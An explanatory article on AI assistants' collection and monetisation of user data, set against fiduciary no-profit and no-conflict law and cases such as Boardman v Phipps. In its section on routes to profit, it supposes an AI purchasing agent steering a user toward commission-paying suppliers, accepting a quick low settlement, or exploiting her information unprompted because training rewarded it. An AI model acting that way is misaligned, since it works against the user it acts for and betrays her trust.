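# Should AI assistants ever profit their developer from information gained serving users?

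## What do AI assistants learn about their users, and how can that make money?

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are programs that use language models to answer requests in ordinary language. People ask them about their health, money and work, and the companies that run them keep much of what people type, which is worth money. The law has long forbidden lawyers, trustees and others who act on someone's behalf to keep a profit from a client's information unless the client knowingly agreed, even if the client lost nothing. Whether the same rule should apply to AI companies depends first on what they learn about their users and what they can do with it.

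Ruth, an invented user, runs a small catering firm in Ohio and uses an assistant on its free plan. Early in the month she asks why her left hand goes numb at night, and mentions her age and her mother's multiple sclerosis. A week later she pastes in a plan for selling low-potassium meals to dialysis clinics, with her costs and the names of two interested clinics. At the end of the month she uploads her contract with a refrigeration supplier who delivered late, and tells the assistant that she wants to demand $20,000 but would settle for $9,000. Her doctor, accountant and lawyer might each have heard one of these things, but only the assistant has all three.

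Ruth is the user. The developer is the company that trains and runs the assistant, though sometimes another company, called the deployer, runs it. For example, a bank may rent a model from OpenAI and add its own name and instructions. Who runs the assistant affects whose promises apply. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) excludes content that OpenAI processes for business customers, because separate agreements govern that content.

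An assistant that also acts for Ruth, by emailing the supplier or ordering stock, is an AI agent. In law, however, an agent is a person or company that has agreed to act for someone else, the principal, under the principal's direction, and owes the principal loyalty while doing so. An AI agent is software and cannot owe anyone a legal duty. If Ruth has an agent in the legal sense, it is the developer or the deployer, and whether either qualifies is an open question.

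### How many people disclose such things

ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by late September 2026, according to OpenAI figures in the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026). Just over 100 million of its users pay, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), a Chinese digest of a Bloomberg report. So roughly nine in ten don't pay for a subscription, which gives OpenAI a reason to look for other income.

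More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* reported that the figure was 230 million in January. More than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT about money, according to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026). These figures count everyone who asks, including people who disclose very little, such as someone who asks what a statin does.

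The best evidence of what users disclose comes from chat histories they have donated to researchers. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) used a language model to label 1.24 million messages from ChatGPT users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. The model flagged personal information in 34.5% of them. A quarter of the flagged messages, or nearly 9% of all messages, contained information about jobs or education. By the same calculation, about 2% of all messages contained information about wealth or salary, and slightly under 2% about physical or mental health.

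That last number is much lower than the one in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026), which found personal health data in about 21% of 179,057 conversations donated by people in the same four countries. Much of the gap comes from what each study counted. A conversation contains many messages and needs only one disclosure to qualify. Zaman and Hoque also counted diet and exercise habits, and an age or occupation that someone gave as background to a health question. They rated two-thirds of their health conversations low-risk. The ones that would worry most people, with stigmatised conditions, identifying details or the name of a clinic, were 3.6% of the total. That share would still be an enormous number if applied to 1.2 billion people, but the donors may not be representative. They were paid crowdworkers, mostly under 35, and people with the most to hide probably don't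 donate their histories.

Evidence on business secrets is thinner. An essay on the OECD's AI policy site, *When your AI knows you better than anyone*, cites a study of 300 tools in which over 4% of prompts and 20% of uploaded files contained confidential information. If those figures are roughly right, Ruth's contract is a more typical leak than her pasted plan.

People tell AI assistants so much partly because nobody seems to be listening. Participants in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) described telling chatbots things they would not tell another person, often while using the system for something unrelated. Assistants also ask for information. One woman in *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), which dealt with sexual and reproductive health, said, "ChatGPT is the only place where it would proactively ask me for information." A search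 engine would have answered Ruth's query about her hand with links, but an assistant asks how long the problem has been going on and whether anyone in the family has had something similar, and her answer puts her mother's illness in the record.

### What the developer holds at the end of the month

An assistant's developer can collect more than Ruth's messages and the contract. OpenAI lists prompts, files, images, audio and video among the data it collects, along with approximate location, device details and a record of which features a person uses and when. If Ruth connects her phone's contacts, the company also uploads her address book, including people who have never used its services. It already has information about the supplier, the two clinics and Ruth's mother, none of whom agreed to its collection.

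Connected accounts give an assistant information that Ruth would never type out. ChatGPT users in the United States can link medical records and Apple Health, and those on the Plus and Pro plans can link bank accounts, which lets the assistant see their balances, transactions, investments and debts. OpenAI keeps linked health records, and any conversation that draws on them, out of model training and ad targeting. Whether it can train on a symptom Ruth types herself, or on a conversation that uses her linked bank accounts, depends on her ordinary training setting. Privacy campaigners worry most about assistants combining information from different sources. Privacy International's *Your future AI Assistant still needs to earn your trust* (2025) gives the example of a playlist titled "depressing songs". A music service already knows about the playlist, but an assistant can compare it with the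 user's latest text messages and work out who caused the mood.

Some assistants also have a memory, which carries notes about the user from one conversation to the next. ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, that first version relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember something. The newer system works in the background, reading across many past chats to write a summary of the user, which the user can open and correct. But even the older system rarely waited for an instruction. Zaman and Hoque examined 7,051 saved memories, searching the message just before each one for phrases like "save to memory" in several languages, and found such a request in fewer than 5% of cases. Their method would miss unusual wordings, but not often enough to change that conclusion. A user who leaves memory switched on has arguably allowed all this, but she may not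 expect a passing complaint to be saved as a lasting fact about her. In examples that the researchers disguised for privacy, a question about a current ailment became "User experiences a persistent dry cough", and Ruth's numb hand could be recorded the same way.

A developer can also infer things that users never told it. Zaman and Garimella removed every message in which users stated their age, gender, religion or similar traits, and asked an open-weight model, Llama 3.3, to guess those traits from the rest. They scored the guesses from 0 to 1, with lower scores when the model missed members of a group or put the wrong people in it. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. For the typical user, 5% of the history was enough to settle country and gender. The model mistook half the women for men, largely because it treated technical questions as a sign that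 the user was male, and it placed nobody over 45 in the right age bracket. Among 212 Indian users who donated both their Google searches and their ChatGPT logs, the searches were better for predicting income, while the chats were better for predicting education and voting preference.

This is evidence of what is possible with a model that anyone can download, not of what OpenAI does. OpenAI states that it does not process sensitive data to infer characteristics about users. Guesses about users can earn money even when some are wrong, as long as they are right more often than chance.

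The last kind of information is patterns across all users. OpenAI removes identifying details from user data or pools it, then uses the result to study how people use its services, add features and do research. It promises not to re-identify anyone unless the law requires it. Deleting a chat doesn't always remove its contents from this data. OpenAI removes deleted chats within 30 days, but one of the exceptions is material it has already separated from the account of a user who allowed training. If Ruth had allowed training and deleted her dialysis plan in December, OpenAI could still keep any material from it that it had separated from her account in November.

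### Four routes from information to gain

**Advertising** is the most familiar way to make money from this information. OpenAI shows ads to people on its Free and Go plans. It personalises them using signals that include the topic of the current conversation, past chats, memory and earlier reactions to ads, according to PPC Land, a trade site for online advertising. After discussing her business plan, Ruth might see an ad for a small-business lender. The lender would gain a customer and the developer a fee. Ruth may get a good loan, or she may pay two percentage points more in interest than if she had spent an hour comparing lenders. She won't see which of her conversations prompted the ad, or what would have appeared if she hadn't mentioned the clinics.

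**Model training** gives the developer a better product to sell to everybody, including Ruth. She usually loses almost nothing, since her messages are a few among billions. The exception is knowledge that hardly anyone else has. If very few people have ever costed low-potassium catering for dialysis clinics, a model trained on her figures could conceivably help a competitor who asked the right question. Ruth can check in her settings whether training on her chats is allowed, but she can't find out whether a particular message made any difference.

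The third route, **strategic use**, covers a developer that draws on user information to choose products, compete with its customers, invest or bet. It could read Ruth's plan to do this, but patterns across many users would usually be enough. If four hundred caterers asked about kidney diets in a single quarter, a developer could respond by building a meal-planning tool or buying shares in a company that runs dialysis clinics. The developer gains, or perhaps an employee who saw the data. Ruth loses if the tool takes her customers. If the developer buys shares, the loser is whoever sold them too cheaply, who may never have used an assistant. Of the four routes, this is the hardest for a user to notice, because a rival product looks the same whether its maker read the logs or had the idea independently. It is also the most speculative. OpenAI lists developing new features among its uses of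 personal data, but not investing.

The fourth is **action by the AI agent itself**. Suppose Ruth lets the assistant, which has the $9,000 figure, negotiate with the refrigeration supplier. If the developer earns a fee for each dispute that closes, it earns as much from a quick settlement at $9,000 as from a hard-won one at $16,000, and gets the money sooner. Or she asks the assistant to find a new supplier, and it favors one that pays the developer a commission. OpenAI has already described how users could go from a credit card recommendation to a submitted application inside ChatGPT, through work with partners such as the financial software company Intuit. If a card issuer paid for each application, the developer would have a financial interest in every recommendation. Ruth would see the settlement or the new fridge, but not the offers that the agent passed over. She would also have fewer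 chances to check. Privacy International points out that an assistant that acts needs access to messages, calendars, contacts and location, and that its makers face some temptation to remove the "friction" of asking the user. An agent might also exploit the information it has without any instruction from the developer, because its training happened to reward that.

### Disclosure, internal use and steering

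Public debate about this tends to group three different acts under privacy. Disclosure means passing Ruth's information to someone outside the company. Internal use means the company uses it for its own purposes. Steering means using it to influence what Ruth sees, believes or does.

OpenAI's policy covers disclosure and internal use in separate sections. It lists disclosures to vendors, affiliates, some marketing partners and public authorities, and to the buyer if the company changes hands or goes bankrupt. Internal uses include training, research and personalising ads. A revised policy took effect on September 10, 2026. ConductAtlas, which tracks such documents, summarises it in broadly similar terms, saying that OpenAI trains on user data unless the user opts out, personalises ads on the two cheaper plans, and shares some data with marketing partners. Steering has no separate section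 but is spread across the entries on personalisation. Most of the time, it is what users want from an assistant that knows them.

Disclosure, internal use and steering can occur separately. Handing over Ruth's chats under a court order is disclosure, but the developer makes no money from it. The meal-planning tool involves internal use without disclosure or steering. A lender's ad can involve both internal use and steering without the lender learning anything about the conversation, because the developer matches the ad to the user and the lender only pays for the placement. Advertisers may also give information to the developer. OpenAI says they may send it data about what users bought so that it can measure whether the ads worked.

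A developer could therefore encrypt Ruth's messages, let no outsider read them, and keep every promise of confidentiality it made to her, while still collecting the lender's fee, launching the competing product and taking the supplier's commission. Similarly, a lawyer could keep a client's file confidential but use it to decide to buy the land next to the client's planned development. The rule against secret profits applies to that lawyer even if no one else ever sees the file.

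## What do the no-profit and no-conflict rules forbid?

The lawyer who bought the land next to her client's development would probably have to give the client her profit on it, even if the client never wanted the land. She is a fiduciary, someone who has undertaken to act for another person and must put that person's interests first within the task. Under the no-profit rule, which English judges have applied since 1726, a fiduciary may not keep a gain made through her position, or from information she acquired in it, unless the other person gave informed consent, meaning that they knew all the facts that mattered and agreed she could keep it. Lawyers often call such a gain a secret profit. The term is slightly misleading because, as Lord Briggs pointed out in the UK Supreme Court's *Rukhadze and others (Appellants) v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another (Respondents)* (2025), the client may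 know about the profit and still be able to claim it.

The no-conflict rule forbids a fiduciary to act, without informed consent, where her own interest could conflict with her duty. Suppose a trustee sells trust land to a partnership that he belongs to. He would gain from a low price at the trust's expense, so he has broken the rule even if the price was fair. The beneficiaries can have the sale undone without proving that his interest affected his decision. However, Lord Upjohn, whose test later judges adopted, required a "real sensible possibility of conflict", not one that somebody could merely imagine.

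Lord Briggs illustrated the no-profit rule with horse racing. A director of a car company can bet on horses in his spare time and keep his winnings. But if an executive director of a racing stable uses what he learned at work to place his bets, he owes the winnings to the company unless it agrees to let him keep them. This is true even if he runs the stable properly and it loses nothing.

Judges disagree about whether the no-profit and no-conflict rules are separate. Lord Upjohn thought the no-profit rule was part of the no-conflict rule, and Lord Burrows took broadly the same view in a 2025 case. Lord Leggatt, who sat on the same case, argued that they are separate. Once a job ends, the former fiduciary has no more decisions to make for the client that self-interest could distort, so the no-conflict rule stops applying, but she still can't exploit what she learned. *Accounting for Profits*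 (2025), a note on the case in the Cambridge Law Journal, finds that Lord Leggatt's view explains the older decisions better. It adds that the point rarely matters, because a fiduciary who profits from the position almost always has a conflict as well. The distinction can matter for information, though, because people can profit from what a client told them without having any decision to make for the client.

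### A market, two cinemas and a textile company

In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of a market's profits for a child. The landlord refused to renew the lease for the child, so the trustee took a new one for himself. Lord King, the Lord Chancellor, did not accuse the trustee of fraud but still ordered him to transfer the lease to the child and pay over what he had earned from it. Lord King admitted it might seem hard that the trustee was "the only person of all mankind who might not have the lease", but he thought the consequences of any other rule were too obvious to spell out. Lord Leggatt takes him to mean that a trustee who could take the lease after a refusal might engineer the refusal, or not try very hard to prevent it.

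In *Regal (Hastings) Ltd v Gulliver* (1942), the House of Lords extended this to company directors. A company that owned a cinema in Hastings wanted to lease two more through a subsidiary. The landlord wanted the directors to guarantee the rent personally unless the subsidiary had £5,000 of capital. Some of the directors objected to the guarantee, and they decided the company could afford to put in only £2,000. To raise the rest, four directors bought 500 shares each at £1, the company's solicitor, Garton, bought another 500, and the chairman, Gulliver, found outside investors for the last 500. Three weeks later they all sold, at a profit of £2 16s. 1d. a share, or about £1,402 on each block of 500.

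The company's new owners then made it sue. Two lower courts found for the directors, who had acted in good faith, but the House of Lords ordered the four who had bought shares to pay. Lord Russell held that they were liable simply because they had made a profit through their position. It didn't matter whether they were honest, whether the company could have bought the shares itself, or whether it had lost anything. Gulliver was not liable because he had bought nothing. Nor was Garton, because the board had invited him to buy, which counted as the company's consent. The board could not excuse its own members in the same way, because that required a shareholders' vote. The new owners had agreed to the price of the shares, so when the company received the money, they in effect got back part of what they had paid.

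*Regal* is not quite a clean case of profit without loss. Lord Russell pointed out that the company would have owned the whole subsidiary under the original plan, so its shareholders received a smaller part of the sale price than they otherwise would have. Whether that was a real loss depends on whether the company could have found another £3,000, and the people who decided it couldn't were the ones who bought the shares.

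The House of Lords' decision in *Boardman v Phipps* (1966) is harder on the fiduciary. Boardman was solicitor to a family trust that owned 8,000 of the 30,000 shares in a textile company. While acting for the trustees, he got detailed information about the company and saw that its managers were running it badly and that its assets were worth far more than its shares cost. The trust had neither the money nor the legal power to buy more shares. Boardman and one of the trust's beneficiaries, Tom Phipps, bought nearly all the other shares with their own money, took control, sold parts of the business and returned cash to the shareholders. The trust made about £47,000 on its shares, and the two men made about £75,000 on theirs.

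The two active trustees had agreed to the purchases, but Boardman never got the informed consent of all three. Another beneficiary, John Phipps, sued. The trial judge awarded him five-eighteenths of the profit, matching his share of the trust, after deducting the buyers' expenses and a "liberal" allowance for their work and skill. Before the allowance, his share of the £75,000 was just under £21,000.

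The House of Lords upheld the award by three votes to two. The majority held that Boardman had used information and an opportunity he got as the trust's agent. Two of them also saw a conflict of interest, because the trustees might have asked Boardman whether to seek a court's permission to buy the shares themselves. The dissenters, Viscount Dilhorne and Lord Upjohn, thought this fanciful, since one of the active trustees had testified that he would not consider buying under any circumstances. Lord Leggatt agreed with the dissenters about the conflict, but didn't think this made the decision wrong. Boardman's purchase gave him and the trust the same interest in the company's success, but he was still liable for using what he had learned. In *Proprietary relief in Boardman v Phipps*, Hicks describes the case as the one that has taught generations of law students how harsh, even unfair, the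 duty of loyalty can be.

The rule doesn't cover everything a person learns at work. The trial judge in *Boardman* said it applied only to knowledge that could be described as the property of the trust or business. In *Aas v Benham* (1891), a partner used information from his firm to set up a company in a different line of business, and he kept the money because the new business was outside the scope of the partnership. Directors who leave a company can also take their general knowledge and expertise with them. The judges in *Boardman* disagreed about whether information can be property. Lord Leggatt thought they were mostly arguing about different things, and that the question is whether, as between the client and the fiduciary, only the client has the right to use the information.

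### Would the fiduciary have made the money anyway?

The 2025 case began when Arkadi Patarkatsishvili, a very rich Georgian businessman, died in 2008. His assets were scattered around the world and often hidden, and a firm began tracing them for his family while it negotiated a contract for the work. Three men who worked for the firm or an associated partnership left in 2011, after disparaging the firm's owner to the family. The following year they won the contract for themselves, and it eventually earned them $179 million after expenses. The trial judge let them keep a quarter of that for their work, skill and risk, and ordered them to pay over the other $134 million plus interest.

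The three men asked the UK Supreme Court to adopt a "but for" test, under which a fiduciary would give up only the profit he would not have made without breaching his duty. Courts already use this test for compensation. If a driver doing 40 in a 30 zone hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the injury would have happened at 30. The men argued that they could have resigned earlier, behaved impeccably and still won the contract. Failing that, they wanted to keep half the profit, because the trial judge had found that they would probably have agreed to a 50% share if everyone had stayed together.

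All seven justices dismissed the appeal, but they gave four different sets of reasons. Lord Briggs, writing for four of them, held that the profit belongs to the client from the moment the fiduciary receives it, so handing it over is a duty in itself, unrelated to making up for a loss. He also objected on practical grounds that the fiduciary would hold most of the evidence about what might have happened, and that few clients would risk an expensive lawsuit on such a question. Fiduciaries would also have less reason to ask permission first, because they could take the money and argue later that the client would have said yes. Lord Burrows thought it would be absurd, for example, to let an agent who takes a bribe argue that the client might have allowed him to keep some of it.

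Lord Leggatt thought the law already contained a "but for" test, and that the three men had misapplied it. Their wrong was taking the contract, so the right comparison was with what they would have made if they had resigned and not taken the contract, which was nothing. He agreed that it was irrelevant whether the client would have consented. Lady Rose thought any change of this size was a matter for Parliament.

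The disagreement between Lord Leggatt and the majority can make a large difference to how much a defendant must pay. In *Murad v Al-Saraj* (2005), a man bought a hotel with two sisters and was supposed to contribute £500,000 in cash, but £369,000 of this was really a secret commission from the seller. The trial judge found that if he had told the truth, the sisters would still have bought the hotel with him but would have given him a smaller share of the profit. The Court of Appeal made him give up his entire share. Lord Leggatt called this irrational and would probably have taken only the commission. On Lord Briggs's approach, what the sisters would have agreed to doesn't matter.

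The profit must still be linked to the position. Lord Briggs asked whether the profit in fact owed its existence, to a significant extent, to property, information or some other advantage that came with the position. He declined to set a more precise test, which leaves room for argument about money made indirectly. The three men kept a later investment worth $54.4 million because the trial judge found its connection with their work for the family too weak. Wilde, who teaches law at the University of Reading, has questioned the court's approach to causation and, at least in part, the outcome.

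### American agents, lawyers and doctors

American judges often rely on the Restatements, summaries of the common law published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under section 8.05 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an agent may not use the principal's confidential information for the agent's own purposes or anyone else's. The principal need not show harm. In an example from the previous edition, very close to that of the lawyer's land, a company officer knows where the company is going to build and buys land nearby before prices rise. The officer owes the company the profit even if the purchases did it no harm.

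American lawyers are subject to two standards. Most states base their disciplinary codes on the American Bar Association's Model Rules, and rule 1.8(b) forbids a lawyer to use a client's information to the client's disadvantage without informed consent. This is a harm standard, the weaker kind of rule, because it lets the lawyer profit from the information as long as the client is no worse off. But section 60 of another Restatement, on the law governing lawyers, requires a lawyer who uses a client's confidential information for financial gain outside the practice of law to hand over the profit, even if the client wasn't harmed. So an American lawyer who bought the land next door might keep her licence but have to give up her profit. The exception for legal practice lets lawyers use what they learn about the law in one client's case to help the next client.

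California's highest court was less generous to a patient in *Moore v Regents of the University of California* (1990). John Moore had a rare leukaemia. His doctor at UCLA, David Golde, had Moore's spleen removed in 1976, and for about seven years Moore travelled from Seattle to give blood and other samples. According to Moore's complaint, Golde knew Moore's cells were commercially valuable and did not tell him. Golde developed a cell line from them, and the university patented it. A biotechnology company gave Golde rights to 75,000 shares and agreed to pay him and the university at least $330,000.

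The court rejected Moore's claim that the defendants had taken his property, partly because it feared that making everyone who handled the cells liable would discourage research. But it allowed him to sue Golde for breach of fiduciary duty or lack of informed consent, because doctors must tell patients about research or financial interests that may affect their medical judgment. This is much closer to the no-conflict rule than to the no-profit rule, since Moore could sue over Golde's silence but had no automatic claim to what Golde earned. Justice Mosk, dissenting, thought the remaining claim was of little use. To win, a patient would have to prove that he would have refused the treatment if he had known, and few people who need an operation would refuse it because the surgeon might make money. Lord Briggs later saw the same weakness in a similar "but for" test for English fiduciaries.

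### Why take the profit if nobody lost anything?

One reason is that the fiduciary usually knows what happened and the client doesn't. In 1802 Lord Eldon refused to let a solicitor buy from a bankrupt's estate that he was helping to administer. He said that no court could discover the truth in most such cases, so courts had to undo honest purchases along with dishonest ones. The judges in *Regal* quoted him, and their own case supports his point, because a court would have had to rely largely on the directors to find out whether the company could have raised the extra £3,000. In *Parker v McKenna* (1874) Lord Justice James refused to hear evidence about whether the client had suffered, because he thought it too dangerous for clients to let agents demand such an inquiry.

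Another reason is that temptation affects honest people too. Lord Herschell said in 1896 that he thought the rule came from the danger, human nature being what it is, that a person with something to gain will be swayed by it, rather than from morality. Such a person may not notice, which is why good faith is no defence. Someone who wants the shares will easily believe that the client doesn't, and under a harm standard that person would be the first to judge whether the client was going to lose anything.

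Both reasons would be weaker if a court had a complete record of what the fiduciary knew and did, because it could then perhaps separate the harmless profits from the harmful ones. Another argument, based on where the opportunity came from, doesn't depend on missing evidence. In *Shallcross v Oldham* (1862), a ship's master could not find anyone willing to pay a decent rate to send cargo, so he bought some coal himself, paid the ship's owner for carrying it, and sold it at a profit. The owner had been paid for space that might otherwise have gone empty, but the court still gave the owner the profit on the coal because the ship was his.

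Lord Leggatt explains that a client in this position has a right to more than non-interference. The fiduciary must use the ship, or the information, only for the client's benefit. Compensation can make up for interference, but if the fiduciary has used either for himself, the closest a court can come to undoing that is to give the client the profit. The argument suits information well, since one person can usually use it without stopping anyone else from doing so. But it assumes that the client has an exclusive right to the use in question, and *Aas v Benham* shows that this isn't always so.

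### Honest fiduciaries and lost opportunities

Boardman lost in court even though he had risked his own money and made the trust £47,000. He and Tom Phipps would have borne any loss on their own shares if the price had fallen. The legal scholar Gareth Jones argued in 1968 that a client should have no claim to a profit that the fiduciary did not make at the client's expense. Lord Leggatt had some sympathy for the critics. He could find no real justification in *Regal* or *Boardman* for ignoring that the fiduciaries had acted honestly, benefited their clients and needed to invest their own money to do it. He said an argument for departing from the two decisions would deserve serious consideration on facts like those.

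The usual reply is that a fiduciary can avoid Boardman's position by asking first, and that one who doesn't ask still gets his expenses back and may get an allowance for his work. But the allowance is rather unreliable, because fiduciaries can't predict how much they will get. Lord Briggs thought this unpredictability useful because it adds to the deterrent, but *Accounting for Profits* finds his argument unconvincing and criticizes the basis of the allowance as still opaque. Judges also don't reserve the allowance for honest people. The three men in the 2025 case had resigned in bad faith and still kept a quarter of their profits, though Lord Burrows would normally give nothing to someone who broke the rules deliberately.

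John Langbein, another critic, argued in 2005 that the rule wastes good opportunities. He summed up the judges' message to trustees as "Thou shalt not create value for thy trust beneficiary". If Boardman had known the law and left the company alone, the trust would have been £47,000 poorer. Lord Briggs answered that the rule exists to make fiduciaries get permission before they start, and that a fiduciary with a good plan should be able to explain it. This works when someone can give permission, but less well when the client is a child, as in *Keech*, or when hundreds of people would have to agree. The judges argued from old cases and human nature, without figures on how many good deals the rule prevents, so it's hard to tell how large the waste is. It is probably largest where the fiduciary supplied most of the money and effort, and smallest where he only took a commission or acted on something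 the client had told him.

### One field under three standards

Suppose that Helen, an English solicitor, acts for a man who is secretly buying a site for a hotel. A month after her work ends, but before the plans become public, it occurs to her to buy the field next door, and she buys it from a farmer for £100,000. Her client doesn't want the field and couldn't have paid for it. When the hotel opens, she sells the field for £160,000.

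Under the harm standard Helen keeps the £60,000, because her client is no worse off. Under the no-conflict rule taken alone, she also keeps it, since she had no more advice to give him that owning the field could have distorted. Under the no-profit rule she owes him the £60,000, perhaps less an allowance, because she made it from what was in his file. The farmer, who might have held out for more if he had known about the hotel, gets nothing under any of the three. With slightly different facts the results change:

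| What Helen does | Harm standard | No-conflict rule | No-profit rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the field after her work ends and sells at a gain | Keeps the gain | No breach | Owes the client the gain |
| Buys it while advising on where to put the hotel's entrance, gives sound advice, and sells at a gain | Keeps the gain | Breach | Owes the client the gain |
| Does the same, but sells at a loss | Owes nothing | Breach | Has no gain to hand over |
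| While still advising, buys land that the client needs for a car park and resells it to him for more | Owes the client his loss | Breach | Owes the client the gain |

The sums can differ even in the last row, where Helen has to pay under both the harm standard and the no-profit rule. If she bought the car park for £100,000 and sold it to her client for £160,000, when he could have bought it himself for £110,000, he has lost £50,000 and she has gained £60,000.

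## Do these rules bind the developer of an AI assistant?

Helen owes her client the £60,000 because she is a solicitor, and English judges have long treated solicitors as fiduciaries. They treat trustees, company directors, partners and most agents the same way. Developers of AI assistants aren't on this list, but judges can add someone who has taken on a fiduciary's role. Erickson (2026) writes in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that assistants currently owe their users no fiduciary duty. Marks thinks in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that judges could recognise one without waiting for legislation.

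### Car dealers, wine waiters and the test for loyalty

A recent British case about car loans shows how hard it is to prove that someone is a fiduciary. In 2017 a Mr Johnson agreed to buy a used car. The dealer told him in writing that it would look for the most suitable loan from its panel of lenders, and that it might receive a commission. It didn't tell him that the lender would pay it £1,650.95, about a quarter of what he borrowed, or that this lender had first refusal on its customers. He and other buyers sued their lenders, arguing that the dealers were fiduciaries and the commissions were secret profits. The UK Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Ltd* (2025).

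Judges have held that a fiduciary duty requires an undertaking. A person must take responsibility for managing someone else's property or affairs, and must know, or ought to know, that the other person will expect single-minded loyalty. The undertaking doesn't have to be spoken or even conscious, because judges look at what the person did. In an older case, a man who appointed himself to manage land for heirs not yet identified owed them fiduciary duties. The role usually involves discretion, the power to make decisions that affect the other person's interests.

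Vulnerability and reliance are typical of the people fiduciaries serve, but they don't create a fiduciary duty. A diner can rely on a wine waiter's advice without expecting him to ignore the restaurant's interest in selling wine. The justices viewed the car dealers in the same way. They said that offering to find the best deal is different from offering to act altruistically. They left room for an exception where only someone who puts their own interests aside could sensibly provide the service.

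The dealers told customers that a commission was possible, and the justices counted this warning as a sign that the dealers weren't fiduciaries. That is awkward, because the same warning would have been much too vague to obtain the customers' informed consent if the dealers had been fiduciaries. A developer could also try to rely on a line in its terms about earning money from partners, which might be too vague to authorise a profit but still help to show that the developer never promised loyalty.

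In the mailing-list thread *UK Supreme Court on Fiduciaries (Again)*, Foster (2025) passes on a good objection from the barrister Matthew Hoyle. Most fiduciaries today are professionals who take on the role for commercial reasons, so a commercial motive can't be enough to rule out loyalty. Helen charges a fee, but her client knows about it and has agreed to it. By that reasoning, a subscription to an assistant looks like a solicitor's fee, while income from advertisers looks more like the dealer's commission.

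Ruth lives in Ohio, and American courts have sometimes used looser tests. The law professor Daniel Solove, on his site TeachPrivacy, quotes a 1972 New York decision that based the relationship on one person's trust in another's integrity and fidelity. Benthall and Shekman (2023) write in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* that courts may find a duty where someone cultivates a person's trust, claims expertise, gives advice the person relies on, and has the person's complete trust. An assistant that remembers Ruth's medical history and answers with a specialist's confidence could fit much of that description.

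### Four kinds of assistant

The table applies the British test to four products. The last column is a prediction, since the justices in the car cases did not consider AI.

| Product | Undertaking to act for the user | Discretion over the user's affairs | Vulnerability and reliance | Would a British court find a duty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant that answers questions | Weak, since offering help is what a shop assistant does | Little, because the user decides what to do with the answer | Grow as the user discloses more | Probably not |
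| Companion app | Expresses care, but doesn't offer to manage anything | Little over money or legal affairs, more over mood and attention | Very high for some users | Probably not |
| Health assistant | Stronger if the company markets it as a personal adviser | Some, because it selects which risks and treatments to mention | High, because few users can check the advice | Arguable |
| Purchasing agent | Strong, because it offers to buy on the user's behalf | Large, because it picks the seller and spends the money | High, because the user doesn't see the rejected offers | Quite likely, unless a seller runs it |

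Whether these rules bind the developer of a companion app depends heavily on which test is used. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, cites a survey in which users of one such app felt closer to it than to their closest human friend. After the company changed the companion's behaviour without telling them, the share of posts about mental health in the users' online community rose roughly fivefold. This is good evidence of dependence, but the British test gives dependence little weight, and a companion that mainly listens has no property or affairs to manage.

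The case for the exception is strongest for health assistants. Solove quotes Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke: "Your doctor has a fiduciary duty to you. ChatGPT doesn't." A patient might reasonably give little weight to advice about surgery from someone with a stake in the answer. But Marks points out that a doctor bot is not a doctor, and that people may expect less of it. Whether it owes a duty would depend on how the company markets and designs it, what it tells users about itself, and how they actually rely on it.

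The car dealers couldn't commit a customer to a loan, because the customer signed the agreement personally, and this mattered to the justices. An AI purchasing agent with Ruth's card details can commit her to buying a fridge, which makes the arrangement look like agency in the legal sense. As Kolt (2025) notes in *Governing AI Agents*, software can't be a legal agent, so the duty would fall on a company. If that company is a retailer whose AI agent helps customers choose among its own fridges, it is in the same position as the car dealers.

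A general assistant can become a purchasing agent mid-conversation. British judges accept that someone can be a fiduciary for some activities and not others, so a developer might owe Ruth loyalty while its assistant orders her fridge but not while it discusses her hand. The same limit would apply to the no-profit rule. If she had pasted her dialysis plan into an unrelated conversation, the developer could argue, as the partner did in *Aas v Benham*, that a profit from the plan had nothing to do with the job it took on.

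### Where a duty might come from

In 2001 Ian Kerr, a Canadian legal scholar, raised the idea that companies owe loyalty to the people whose data they hold. Solove raised it in 2004, but the best-known version comes from Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, who proposed in 2016 treating companies that collect personal data as "information fiduciaries". Like doctors and lawyers, these companies know a great deal about people who know very little about them, and Balkin argued that this power brings special duties. He also had a constitutional reason for the proposal. The First Amendment limits how far American governments can restrict the use of information, but he argued that it allows more regulation within a relationship of trust.

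Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, who also write about privacy law, put more weight on design. Their proposed duty of loyalty would forbid companies from building tools or processing data in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them. The duty would apply only to the extent that people have exposed themselves, so it would be greater for a company that knew more about them.

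Marks thinks these proposals never became law because they covered social networks and search engines. A platform such as Facebook has no defined job to do for its users, who don't delegate anything meaningful to it or depend on it as a client depends on an adviser. Companies now market AI systems as advisers, therapists and agents, which are defined jobs that involve that kind of delegation and dependence. Marks also sees a new way the duty could arise. Unlike a hammer, an assistant can create the duty by telling a user that it is on her side and encouraging her to confide in it. The company that provided the assistant would then owe her the duty, even if nobody there had approved those words.

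Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020), in *AI loyalty*, start from the task the assistant performs instead. They were writing about Siri and Alexa, but expected later assistants to make large purchases and negotiate the price of a house. They would consider an assistant loyal if its designers removed clear conflicts of interest, such as rankings that earn the maker money, and told users plainly about any that remained. They don't think disclosure alone is enough. Companies tend to bury it in terms that nobody reads, and if the law forces them to display it, users see so many notices that they dismiss them all. They also suggest that software could be more loyal than a human adviser because it has no salary or pride to protect. That is true of the software, but the company that trains it still needs to make money.

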